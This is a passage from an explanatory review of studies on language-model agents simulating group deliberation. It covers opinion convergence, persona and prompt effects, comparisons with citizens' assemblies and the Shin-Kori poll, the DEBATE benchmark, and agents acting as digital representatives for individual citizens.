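The researchers also started some rooms with all six agents on one side. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms ended with similar results whether they started unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. In GPT-6-luna rooms where every agent initially wanted a better curriculum, all six ended up wanting more childcare, so they could not have been persuaded by an agent who already held that view. The starting side did matter in some cases, such as GPT-6-luna rooms discussing climate technology. Those that started unanimous for renewables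 stayed that way, while those that started unanimous for recycling ended with an average of 2.3 agents for renewables.

These results also show that the leaning depends on the persona. In the debates about American politics, the agents drifted towards the answer the model gave without a political persona. On the two Korean climate questions, GPT-6-sol's answers without a persona were almost the reverse of its answers with one. It put climate adaptation first 1% of the time without a persona and 97% of the time with one, and its answers to the climate technology question mentioned earlier showed a similar reversal. In both cases, the discussions moved towards the answers given with personas. GPT-4.1-mini's discussions of housing moved towards neither set of answers. About four of six agents ended up favouring looser loan limits, which most of the personas had rejected and the model without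 a persona had never chosen. Surveying a model in advance therefore does not reliably predict where its discussions will end.

### The effect that peers did have

Averages could be similar even if peers influence opinions, because opposite shifts in different rooms could cancel out. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each discussion with monologues by the same six agents, then subtracted the difference between two runs of those monologues. With GPT-6-sol, a difference of 0.32 agents per room remained. Across the six models, the remaining difference ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and it was clearly above zero in five of them.

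Most of GPT-6-sol's effect came from the question of whether environmental policy should rely first on penalties or on voluntary efforts, where the extra difference was 1.2 agents per room. This was also the only question that seriously divided GPT-6-sol's personas before the discussion, with 43% choosing penalties. On the other questions, the rooms ended close to unanimous with or without discussion, which left little for peers to change. The monologues therefore show that most of the movement happened without peers, but they are a poor test of how persuasive peers could be where the model has no strong leaning.

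### Restating the first position

Because the survey answers stayed private, an agent that had chosen penalties wrote its first speech without being told so, and could argue for voluntary efforts instead. Some of what the study counts as changes of mind may therefore only reflect that agents weren't told their earlier answers.

Jang and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the first speaking prompt, telling the agent which side it supported. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero with GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% with the other five models. The line also reduced switching when the researchers assigned the sides themselves to match Korean survey results, although up to 27% of agents still switched in one model. Having agents argue for their side in an opening speech reduced switching about as much as the single line.

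The line wasn't in the survey prompts, so it could only have affected the answers through what the agent wrote afterwards. A further experiment with GPT-6-sol confirmed this. When agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, none had left it by the end. But when the researchers hid an agent's own turns from it during the survey, 47% chose the other side. No agents switched when the researchers instead hid the turns of a peer on the same side, which shifts the balance of text equally, so that shift alone doesn't explain the switching.

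The discourse scores gave no sign that the agents' stances were fixed. Rooms in which no agent changed sides scored higher than ordinary rooms on respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2) and reciprocity (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1). *Belief Engine* (2026) tries to make stance changes traceable with an explicit updating rule that ties each change to an argument the agent has read.

One line in the prompt can thus determine whether nearly half the agents switch or almost none do, so neither figure is evidence of how open citizens would be to persuasion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain read three Reddit comments on topics such as universal basic income, and six models then each simulated every person. The people usually kept their opinion, but those who changed it often moved a long way. The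 models changed their answers more often but by smaller amounts, and mostly ended up too close to neutral.

Five of the six models had no clear overall bias in one direction when the prompt included the person's real starting opinion, but the simulation failed when the models had to generate that opinion themselves. Pohl and colleagues warn that this failure could recur in a discussion of several rounds, a problem they call simulation drift, because each round starts from the opinions simulated in the previous one.

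### Agents with a firm commitment

Some evidence suggests that peers do matter. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. After every round the agents rated six statements, three worded for subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with everything would score as neutral. In one version, the personas were firmly committed to a side. When these agents only answered the survey and could see their own past opinions, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds in all five models tested.

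Once discussion was added, the models behaved very differently. With Claude Opus 5, 40% of the committed agents ended on the other side. GPT-5.6-sol's agents moved much closer together. GPT-4.1's two camps stayed apart, and its supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that the interaction caused these shifts. But their control removed both the writing and the peers, and in the Korean rooms writing alone moved the agents. A sealed monologue with committed personas would show whether Claude Opus 5's agents were responding to each other or to their own statements.

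Without firm commitments, Claude Opus 5's agents behaved much as the Korean results would suggest. The spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they only answered the survey, and to 0.16 when they talked. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart without discussion, to a spread of 0.60, and closer together with it, to 0.34, so discussion clearly changed the outcome in that model. A finding about peer influence in one model may therefore not hold in another, even within the same experiment.

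### Splitting the difference over funding

Agents also converge for reasons other than drift towards the model's leaning on the topic. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) studied 18 agents without personas that had to decide how much funding an item should get. They started in favour of full, partial or no funding and met in random pairs 90 times. At each meeting, each agent read the other's opinion and restated its own. The neutral version called the item "Thing A", so the model could hardly have an opinion about it.

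Llama 3 agents nearly always compromised. When they started evenly divided among the three options, 97% ended up supporting partial funding. When 16 of the 18 started in favour of full funding, 93% still ended up supporting partial funding. Partial funding covers any amount between nothing and everything, so some of these agents may have given up only a little. But the two dissenters had far more effect than one would expect in a group of people. The agents praised balance and willingness to compromise in their explanations.

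Most Mistral agents ended up offering no funding or declining to name an amount, because agents in that position tended to stay there. Cisneros-Velarde describes this as a caution bias. A third tendency was to raise ethical objections when the item was "destructive bombs". Even so, 66% of the Llama agents that started evenly divided ended up supporting partial funding. When agents had to pick one of three prepared statements instead of writing freely, the ethical objections had no visible effect, and most groups agreed on partial funding.

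Memory made the agents less likely to change their opinions. When 16 of 18 Llama agents started in favour of full funding, 28% kept that position if they could see their past opinions, compared with 7% if they could see only the latest one.

### Stated views and behaviour in conversation

Researchers who simulate deliberation assume that an agent that reports a firm opinion will defend it. To test this, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, asked agents what they thought about nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola, and how easily other people sway them. They then paired agents for conversations, and another model scored each pair's agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

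The agents seemed consistent in that pairs with similar opinions agreed more. But pairs with directly opposed opinions still had an average agreement score of about 3.6, compared with about 4.2 for pairs with identical opinions, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Giving the agents a political identity that implied a side didn't fix this. The agents' stated openness to persuasion was also no guide to how much agents with opposed opinions would agree. Most opposed pairings that included a more open agent agreed less than those in which both agents said they were stubborn.

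Agents that shared a strong dislike also agreed less than agents that shared a strong liking, and about as much as pairs in which one agent disliked the thing and the other loved it. The model's leaning might explain this, since two agents that oppose immigration could both drift towards acknowledging its benefits. A general tendency to agree with positive statements might also explain it, and the experiment had no negated statements to distinguish the two explanations.

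Mooney and colleagues estimate that the opposed pairs should have scored about 1.8, but this assumes that opponents disagree as strongly as allies agree. People are often polite to opponents, and the study had no human comparison. The seven models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may be more consistent. Inconsistency also appears outside conversation. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares what models say their personas would do with what the models do when playing those personas in the Trust Game, in which players decide how far to trust each other with money. The two often differed, both for individuals and for whole groups.

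### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is a leaning the model acquired in training. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the model changed where the debaters ended up, and Brockers and colleagues got a similar result by training a model on Telegram messages about climate change. The leaning also explains how agents can converge without reading each other, because they all run on the same model. It doesn't by itself explain why the Korean agents had to write something before their opinions changed. One plausible account is that the persona survey puts some agents on the less common side, their first speech follows the model's usual line, and their later survey answers follow the speech. This would fit the results from the monologues, the re-ask and the hidden turns, though nobody has tested the whole sequence directly.

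An agent in a sealed monologue has nobody to please, so agreeableness towards other speakers can't explain why its opinion moves. A habit of saying yes can't explain it either, because the Korean survey asked agents to choose between two positions in random order. A tendency to agree does seem to matter in other settings. The compromises over "Thing A" can't come from an opinion on the item, and in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents converged on agreeing with a statement whether it was positive or negative. Brockers and colleagues found this tendency strong in Llama, reversed in Qwen and near zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok.

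It is less clear that this agreeableness comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and inoffensive. A version of Mixtral retrained to undo some of this training still tended to agree. Survey evidence does suggest that post-training makes responses more uniform. *SimBench* (2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where they are most divided. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found base models better at emulating survey respondents in all three pairs it tested. But these are surveys, and none of the discussion experiments compared a base model with its post-trained version in the same simulated discussions. Chuang and colleagues noted this gap in their own work, which used only post-trained models.

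There is good experimental evidence that agents keep their opinions because they stay consistent with their own earlier text. Hiding an agent's own turns made its opinion start changing again, but hiding a peer's turns did not. *DEBATE* (2025) reports a related result with GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers deleted an agent's initial opinion and first post from its memory, the group's opinions converged about twice as much. The experiments don't show whether the agent is avoiding a contradiction, has been persuaded by the reasons it wrote, or is continuing the most relevant text in its prompt.

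An agent might also read the line about its position as an instruction to defend that side. This probably explains the first speech, since the line states whom the agent supports. It is less likely to explain the later survey answers directly, because the line is no longer in the prompt and the effect largely disappears when the agent's speeches are hidden. The agent may therefore follow the instruction in its first speech, then answer the survey to be consistent with what it has said. Jang and colleagues leave the question open. In a separate test, though, agents also tended to adopt an argument against their own position when it was labelled as their own last turn, with no instruction to take that side.

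## Comparisons with recorded human deliberations

The controlled experiments compare agents with other agents, so they can help explain why an agent's opinion changed, but they can't show whether a person in its place would have changed their mind too. To find out, researchers have compared simulated groups with records of real ones. No single record covers everything a simulation has to match. The assembly data consist of members' survey answers before and after deliberating, a Korean deliberative poll published only totals for its later surveys, and the largest set of logged conversations comes from strangers chatting online in pairs.

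### Twelve assemblies and five identical agents

Flechtner made the largest comparison with citizens' assemblies, using a simulation environment called DelibSim. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference abstract, presents DelibSim as an open benchmark. The comparison covered twelve topics that real assemblies had discussed, including Swiss health care, begging in Uppsala and the Fremantle bridge. Flechtner tested eleven configurations of models from five families. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, some were tested both with and without extended reasoning, and two configurations mixed families within a group. Each configuration ran every topic five times under each of three conditions: a short instruction to deliberate, a longer one about how to deliberate well, and a survey that the agents answered twice with no discussion in between. That makes 1,980 runs, of which 660 were survey-only.

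The agents in these runs had no personas. All five received the same topic and instruction, and except in the mixed groups, they ran on the same model at a temperature of zero. The runs are a fair test of what happens when someone asks a model to deliberate with itself, but they don't simulate a particular public.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
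| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before deliberation | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The agents scored about as well as people on discourse quality. The human score comes from speeches at Europolis, a deliberative poll, rather than from the twelve assemblies, so it doesn't measure how people discussed these topics. The gap of 0.04 would hardly matter on a scale of this length, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052 after a correction for multiple tests).

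The agents' scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 against 0.43. Most of this difference could come from averaging, which weakens it as evidence that the agents are more uniform. The agents' figure is for whole sessions of ten turns, while the 910 human scores appear to be for single speeches, and averages vary less than the individual scores that go into them. If ten human speeches were independent, the standard deviation of their average score would be 0.43/√10, or about 0.14.

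The agents did worse on the DRI, which measures how consistently a group's agreement on considerations goes with its agreement on policies. With the longer instruction, their DRI rose by 0.029 more than that of groups that only repeated the survey, about 30% of the human gain. With the short instruction, the gain was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. The results also depended heavily on the topic: the gain was about 0.24 for the Fremantle bridge, but the effect was negative for Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents can handle concrete local questions but fail on contested questions of value, where deliberation is most needed.

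Twelve topics are too few to establish that pattern, and the effects on individual topics were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Running each configuration five times doesn't help much, since repeats at a temperature of zero tend to give similar results. The overall gap between agents and people is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for their gains overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for agents and 0.026 to 0.196 for people). Nor are the two gains quite the same quantity. Flechtner subtracted the change in agents that had no discussion, but the human figure is a simple before-and-after difference over an entire assembly rather than ten short speeches.

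The assemblies had an average of 34 respondents, while each simulated group had five agents. This difference has a limited effect on the comparison because the DRI and the diversity measure are both averages over pairs, so five randomly chosen members of an assembly would be expected to have the same score as the whole assembly. However, the score of any one simulated group is much less reliable, because five agents make only 10 pairs and 34 people make 561. A larger group can also raise more arguments, so the discussions themselves may differ.

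The gap in diversity is the clearest result, though it was to be expected with five identical prompts. The groups that mixed several companies' models are more informative. Their starting diversity was only about 9.5, so mixing models is evidently a poor substitute for recruiting a varied group of people.

Flechtner puts more weight on how the answers changed afterward. People's answers moved slightly closer together while the agents' moved slightly apart, which Flechtner calls a reversal of the human pattern. Both changes have simpler possible explanations. The agents started with nearly the same answers, so they had little room to converge, and almost any disturbance would push them apart. The human assemblies had no control group, so some of their convergence could have happened without deliberation. In the 2022 online poll on virtual worlds, disagreement fell more often in the control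 group than among people who deliberated.

According to Flechtner, the agents in the transcripts acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy packages together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged how others framed the problem. When they seemed to differ, they were usually working out separate parts of the same position. A policymaker would learn little from these transcripts about what objections to expect.

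### Giving the agents something to disagree about

This agreement might be due entirely to the identical instructions. To test this, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 deliberations with the value-based personas described earlier, using two models and three topics (the bridge, Swiss health care and Australia's energy future). The personas did produce disagreement, raising starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure of 18.8.

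The DRI did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.058, too uncertain to tell from zero (p = 0.456). To see what had gone wrong, Flechtner looked separately at how far the average pair came to agree on considerations and on policy preferences:

| Change in agreement | People, same topics | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Policy preferences | +0.104 | −0.008 |

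Flechtner infers that people bring their preferences into line with the considerations they share, while agents adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. The inference about agents is doubtful, because such an adjustment should have narrowed the gap between agreement on considerations and agreement on preferences, and raised the DRI. A simpler description is that agreement on considerations rose nearly as much among agents as among people, but the agents' agreement on policies did not increase.

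The prompts may be responsible. Each agent had instructions to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, and its persona also described the policies that viewpoint would support or oppose. An agent that kept its ranking was arguably following its instructions. The personas were also more extreme than most assembly members, because Flechtner built each one from its cluster's most distinctive opinions. On energy, three of the five personas represented only five of the 29 members.

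Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory, which is fair for 60 runs on three topics. Flechtner also says that engineering cannot restore the human kind of diversity, but one pilot can't support that. The pilot shows that one way of adding disagreement failed to make groups reason more consistently. A stronger test would use personas whose spread matched the assembly's and wouldn't tell them to stay consistent.

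Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* takes a related approach, modelling agents on patterns of reasoning and argument observed in real citizens' assemblies to find out whether they could represent perspectives that a small forum lacks. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

### Single models and assembly members

Flechtner reports that Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave DRI surveys to 54 individual models, without having the models discuss the issues, and compared their answers with those of 526 people in 24 deliberations. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the deliberations, and in some of the other five the human scores were unusually low.

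People consistently outperformed 23 of the models, but the other 31 did about as well as people across all the cases. Larger, newer or reasoning-enabled models were not systematically better, so a builder can't solve the problem by choosing the model strongest at mathematics. The comparison also favoured people because they answered after deliberating, while the models had no access to what was said. Deliberation raised the score by about 0.10 in Flechtner's assemblies, so it may explain part of the 0.16 gap.

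In *Triage Against the Machine*, Veri and Niemeyer were more critical of AI's performance on one subject, the regulation of human genome editing. They found that AI does well on specific matters but "dramatically fails to match human deliberation". In their account, it either fails to anticipate the framework that participants come to share or can't integrate the relevant considerations as people do.

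These scores measure how a group or a model reasons, but an official planning a consultation may care more about what the public would conclude. A model could reason differently from citizens and still predict their conclusion. Testing whether it can requires a deliberation with a known outcome.

### Replaying the Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues simulated the 2017 Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They made 498 agents from the poll's first survey, leaving out the respondents' opinions, and placed them in 83 rooms of six. They measured the resume share, which is the percentage who wanted construction to resume among those who had chosen a side.

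| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

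The errors were already present in the first survey, where only Claude-Haiku-5.5's level of support was statistically compatible with the panel's. The models did better on differences between groups. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because these personas included party affiliation. They still missed the groups' actual levels of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

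The panel's support for resuming rose slightly after presentations and study materials. Among the six models, reading two short summaries lowered support in five, by up to 28 points. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash came close to the panel's figure at this stage, but they did so because their support fell while the panel's rose.

After three rounds of discussion, a majority of the agents favored halting construction under all six models, whereas the panel had recommended resuming it. Discussion among the agents did not improve the predictions, which missed the panel's final share by an average of 17.7 points after discussion and 15.3 points after sealed monologues.

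The panel's share was 59.3% before the three-day session and 59.2% after it, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly exact. A forecast of no change based only on the first survey, which the simulation needed anyway to create its agents, would have been off by 2.2 points, compared with 10.1 for the best model.

This result counts strongly against the six models, but it comes from a single poll in which the overall balance of opinion did not change. Such a poll can expose false predictions of change but cannot test whether models predict real shifts. At America in One Room, a forecast of no change would have missed the 21-point rise in opposition to resettling fewer refugees. Researchers would need to replay several polls, some with large shifts and some without, to learn whether agents ever predict final opinion better than the opening survey does.

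Many panelists also made up their minds during the deliberation, which the steady share doesn't show. In the first survey, 35.8% of the panel was undecided, and by the end only 3.3% was. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. In a separate version of the survey, Jang and colleagues let the agents answer that they were undecided. Depending on the model, 11% to 67% did so at the start and 0% to 27% after the discussion. For a model's final split between resuming, halting and undecided to match the panel's, 13% to 29% of its agents would have had to answer differently. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers couldn't compare how many people and how many agents switched sides.

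### Prior answers, memory and a thin event

Giving the agents more human data brought their results closer to the panel's. When Jang and colleagues told each agent how its respondent had answered the first survey (unless the respondent had been undecided), the final resume shares rose to between 43.2% and 53.8%. The increase came mostly from agents adopting the survey answers in their prompts, with little contribution from better simulated reasoning. For 30% to 49% of the agents that received a survey answer, it contradicted what they had answered after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of those agents ended up on the side of the survey answer.

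Because the test used a past event, its outcome may have been in the models' training data. When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues therefore reran the simulation with a fictional plant name. No model's result came more than two percentage points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7% and Claude-Haiku-5.5's from 36.9% to 20.3%.

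Knowing the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the agents were wrong. If anything, the real name may have made some models look better than they would on a new question. This is uncertain because an invented plant also lacks everything else a model associates with the real one.

The agents' event was also much more limited than the panel's three-day session, with only 18 short statements per room. Jang and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of whether agents reproduce the effect of the session as a whole, so it doesn't show what a fuller simulation would do. Better briefing materials couldn't have corrected the agents' answers to the first survey, though, because the agents gave them before reading anything.

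*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) surveyed people and personas before and after giving both the same balanced information, which makes for a fairer comparison of how they react. Personas running on GPT-5.1 became more hostile towards the opposing party, while people became less hostile. A persona with plausible starting opinions can therefore shift in the opposite direction from people when given new arguments, and comparing only starting opinions would not reveal this.

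### Arguments from a fellow participant

Jang and colleagues also used the Shin-Kori agents to test whether an argument's persuasiveness depends on who makes it. After an agent had read the summaries and chosen a side, they showed it a statement for the other side, taken from a separate simulated discussion. Each agent saw the same statement under four labels, in separate runs. The table gives the percentage of agents that switched sides.

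| Source given for the statement | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own previous turn | 93% | 81% to 93% |
| No source | 75% | 36% to 91% |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 34% | 15% to 76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10% to 57% |

In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. In five of the six, a participant was also less persuasive than an expert. This suggests that discussion and monologue led to such similar results partly because the agents gave other speakers' arguments relatively little weight.

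Nobody ran the same test on the panel, so it's unknown whether 18% is too low. People may also give a stranger's argument less weight than an expert's. The unlabelled statement isn't a neutral baseline, since a model could take it for part of its instructions or for established fact. The first row is the oddest result by human standards. An agent that has just chosen one side nearly always switches when it sees a statement for the other side under its own name, whereas a person would more likely deny having made the statement.

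### Groups that agree too readily

Several comparisons find that simulated groups reach agreement more often than human ones, even though the agents resist each other's arguments. This is possible because agents on the same model can arrive at the same view without persuading one another, as the sealed monologues showed.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses DeliData, a collection of recorded group discussions. Of the 45 human groups in which everybody spoke, 51.1% reached full consensus. Simulated versions of these groups did so 85.2% of the time with a chat model and 95.6% with a reasoning model.

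The size of the gap depends on how one counts people who lose interest. The software kept a disengaged person's last selection on record, whereas every agent had to answer. With those selections included, 24.0% of all human groups reached consensus, and the rate for simulated groups was 62 to 72 percentage points higher. Restricting the comparison to groups in which everyone spoke reduced the gap to between 34 and 44 points. That is still large, and it was about the same when the researchers used only the answers people had submitted. The gap may not carry over to public policy, because agents working on a reasoning task could agree by all reaching the same solution.

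Simulated groups can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation without discussing things the way people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that they reproduce a pattern known from social psychology, in which discussion helps the average member more often than it protects the best member's initial answer. But the agents conformed more than people did, settled on an answer earlier and made less use of information that only one member had. The last difference is the most worrying for a simulation meant to surface arguments, because the group might pass over an unusual concern that a persona was included to raise.

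The most detailed comparison of opinions is *DEBATE*, a benchmark built from conversations among 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics. Members first stated their opinion privately on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5 and explained it. In each of three rounds, they wrote a tweet-length post, then chatted for four minutes with a member they hadn't yet talked to. After the three rounds, they stated their opinion privately again. They were anonymous and had no moderator, no briefing and no decision to make, so the benchmark is closer to a conversation on social media than to a minipublic. Its advantage is that it records what people said, what they privately thought, and exactly what each person had read before writing.

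Each agent simulates one participant, and its prompt contains that person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first post. In one test, the agent sees the real conversation so far and writes the next message. In the other, the agents write the entire conversation from the first post onwards, as they would in an ordinary simulation. A language model then rates every message's stance on the opinion scale, so that the researchers can measure how far each agent's stance is from its human counterpart's in the same round.

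In the first test, the average error ranged from 1.04 points for gpt-5-mini to 1.72 for a small open model. In the second, it rose for all eight models, to between 1.28 and 1.85. Neighbouring answers on the scale are one point apart, so even the best full simulation was off by more than one step on average. The rise shows that errors accumulate when agents respond to each other's messages instead of real ones. A model that predicts the next remark well may therefore still simulate a whole discussion poorly. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a person's own messages within a round can differ in stance.

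The standard deviation of opinions within groups hardly changed among people, in either their posts or their private answers. Among agents, it shrank substantially in both, even though each agent's prompt included the starting opinion of the person it simulated. In the Korean experiments, a reminder of the starting opinion had almost stopped agents from switching sides.

The choice of topics may explain some of the difference. The main results on convergence come from seven statements with a known scientific answer, such as whether the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. Chuang and colleagues had found that agents drift towards the truth on such claims, so the agents here may be converging on what the model learned in training. The other 100 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified, are more like the questions a minipublic faces. The models are also small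 or outdated by the standards of late 2026.

### Training on human conversations

The recorded conversations can also be used to train models. *DEBATE* tried two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the message that the real person wrote next. Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer that message to its own attempt.

On topics left out of training, supervised fine-tuning reduced the error in full conversations from 1.68 to 1.47, and preference optimisation reduced it to 1.36. When new groups discussed topics the model had trained on, supervised fine-tuning left the error unchanged at 1.65, while preference optimisation again reduced it to 1.36. Supervised fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the excess length of the agents' messages on the topics left out of training, while preference optimisation barely changed the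 excess. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced GPT-4o-mini's error in the new groups, from 1.51 to 1.32.

Both methods also brought the small model's convergence much closer to that of human groups. This is the most encouraging result in these comparisons, because the training focused only on the next message and never rewarded a group for keeping its disagreements. It suggests that over-agreement comes partly from how models have learned to converse, and that developers can reduce it.

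Matching a realistic spread of opinions is still a weak test, because the spread can hide individual changes of mind. *DEBATE* reports that its agents still change their opinions differently from people. Researchers could check this person by person using the private answers from before and after each conversation, which they couldn't do with the Shin-Kori panel, but the benchmark's scores so far cover only messages and groups.

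## Agents that speak for a particular person

An agent that speaks or votes for one real person, its principal, has to get that person's views right, and accuracy about a group's average views doesn't help with that. Survey twins give little reason for optimism. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.2. However, some researchers argue that an agent can represent its principal without matching every answer the principal would give.

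### Augmented democracy

Voters in a representative democracy choose between bundles of policies, and few people like everything in the bundle they pick. In 2018, César Hidalgo, a researcher on collective learning, proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen has a software agent that knows their preferences and can decide on proposals one at a time. Its appeal is that citizens could have a say on far more proposals than they have time to study.

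Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict such decisions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half from a short description of each person, such as a left-wing man of 26 with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

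The models also did better in 21 of 24 comparisons than a simple rule under which left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The rule could not predict a preference when both proposals came from the same candidate, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

These models were given only a test volunteer's demographics and political orientation, so they made the same prediction for any two people who matched on those. The 77% therefore measures how well a model predicts the choices of people with a given profile. An agent with that accuracy would get 23 of every 100 choices wrong, and its principal wouldn't know which ones. The models were less accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without a college education. Some also changed their answer in more than 30% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of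 the two proposals.

Predictions of the overall result were more impressive. From the choices of only 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, the researchers could account for roughly 30% of the variation in how often each proposal won its comparisons. Adding a model's predictions for some of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. That would help someone estimating public opinion from a tiny sample, but not a citizen whose agent votes the wrong way. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for use in a real system of augmented democracy.

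*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a later thesis by Gudiño, applies the idea to Swiss lawmakers, who have a much fuller public record. It describes agents built from the lawmakers' speeches, votes and documents between 2003 and 2023. Agents from the same party deliberated and wrote joint statements on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. These statements often covered more of the range of views within the party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. Few citizens have twenty years of recorded positions, so an agent for an ordinary person needs another source of information.

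### Equal outcomes instead of equal words

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave the most careful account of what such an agent, which they call a digital representative, has to achieve. They argue that it doesn't need to make every remark with the same probability as its principal would in the same situation, because much of what people write, such as their spelling or choice of anecdote, makes no difference to the decision. They also argue that comparing single remarks is too lax a test, because small errors can build up as others respond to them.

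Their alternative looks at where the process ends up. A group of participants takes part in a decision mechanism, which is any procedure that turns what they say into an outcome ω. Each participant i has preferences θᵢ, and the payoff gᵢ(ω, θᵢ) measures how good the outcome is for that person. Let τ be the mechanism, π* the way the real participants behave, and π̃ the behaviour of the same group with agents in some or all of the seats. The agents are good representatives if, for every participant,

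E[gᵢ(ω, θᵢ) | π̃, τ] = E[gᵢ(ω, θᵢ) | π*, τ]

where E is the expected value, or the average over many runs. In words, everyone should do as well on average with the agents as they would have done with the people.

An invented example shows how two different texts can pass this test. A mediator drafts the statement "The city should cap rents" and asks Ana for comments. Ana would write that her landlady owns two flats and would sell them if she couldn't pay for repairs. Her agent writes that a cap should allow for maintenance costs. Either comment leads the mediator to change the statement to "The city should cap rents but let owners pass on the cost of repairs". Ana would rate this 8 out of 10, and the other participants' ratings are the same in both cases, so by this test the agent has represented her perfectly. If the agent had just approved the draft, the mediator would have left the statement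 unchanged, and Ana would have rated it 5.

The definition uses averages because mediators don't always react the same way. Suppose the mediator adds the clause about repairs 90% of the time after Ana's comment and 70% of the time after the agent's. Her expected rating is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 in the first case and 7.1 in the second, a shortfall of 0.6.

To measure such shortfalls, Jarrett and colleagues use the quantity

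R = max L(E[g | π*, τ], E[g | π̃, τ])

where g is the list of everyone's payoffs, L is some measure of the difference between two such lists, and the maximum is over all the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration. They call R representativity, although a larger value means a worse representative. They also consider an intermediate standard, which requires agents and people to have equivalent effects at every step. They prove that any agent that meets this standard also leads to equal final payoffs, but that an agent can lead to equal final payoffs without meeting it.

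Taking the maximum over several mechanisms matters because some mechanisms hardly respond to anyone. If the mediator ignored all comments, any agent would count as representing Ana perfectly, even one that wrote nonsense. The definition also leaves out any value Ana places on having her landlady's situation mentioned. It suits a simulation meant to predict what a group would decide, but is less suited to one meant to surface arguments, where the main product is the words that the calculation ignores.

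### The test with a consensus mediator

The test used records from an AI mediator known as the Habermas Machine, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to write statements that a group will approve of. People in Britain took part online in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether the country should adopt a universal basic income. The mediator drafted a consensus statement from these opinions, then revised it using a critique from each person. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques, only the mediator's draft.

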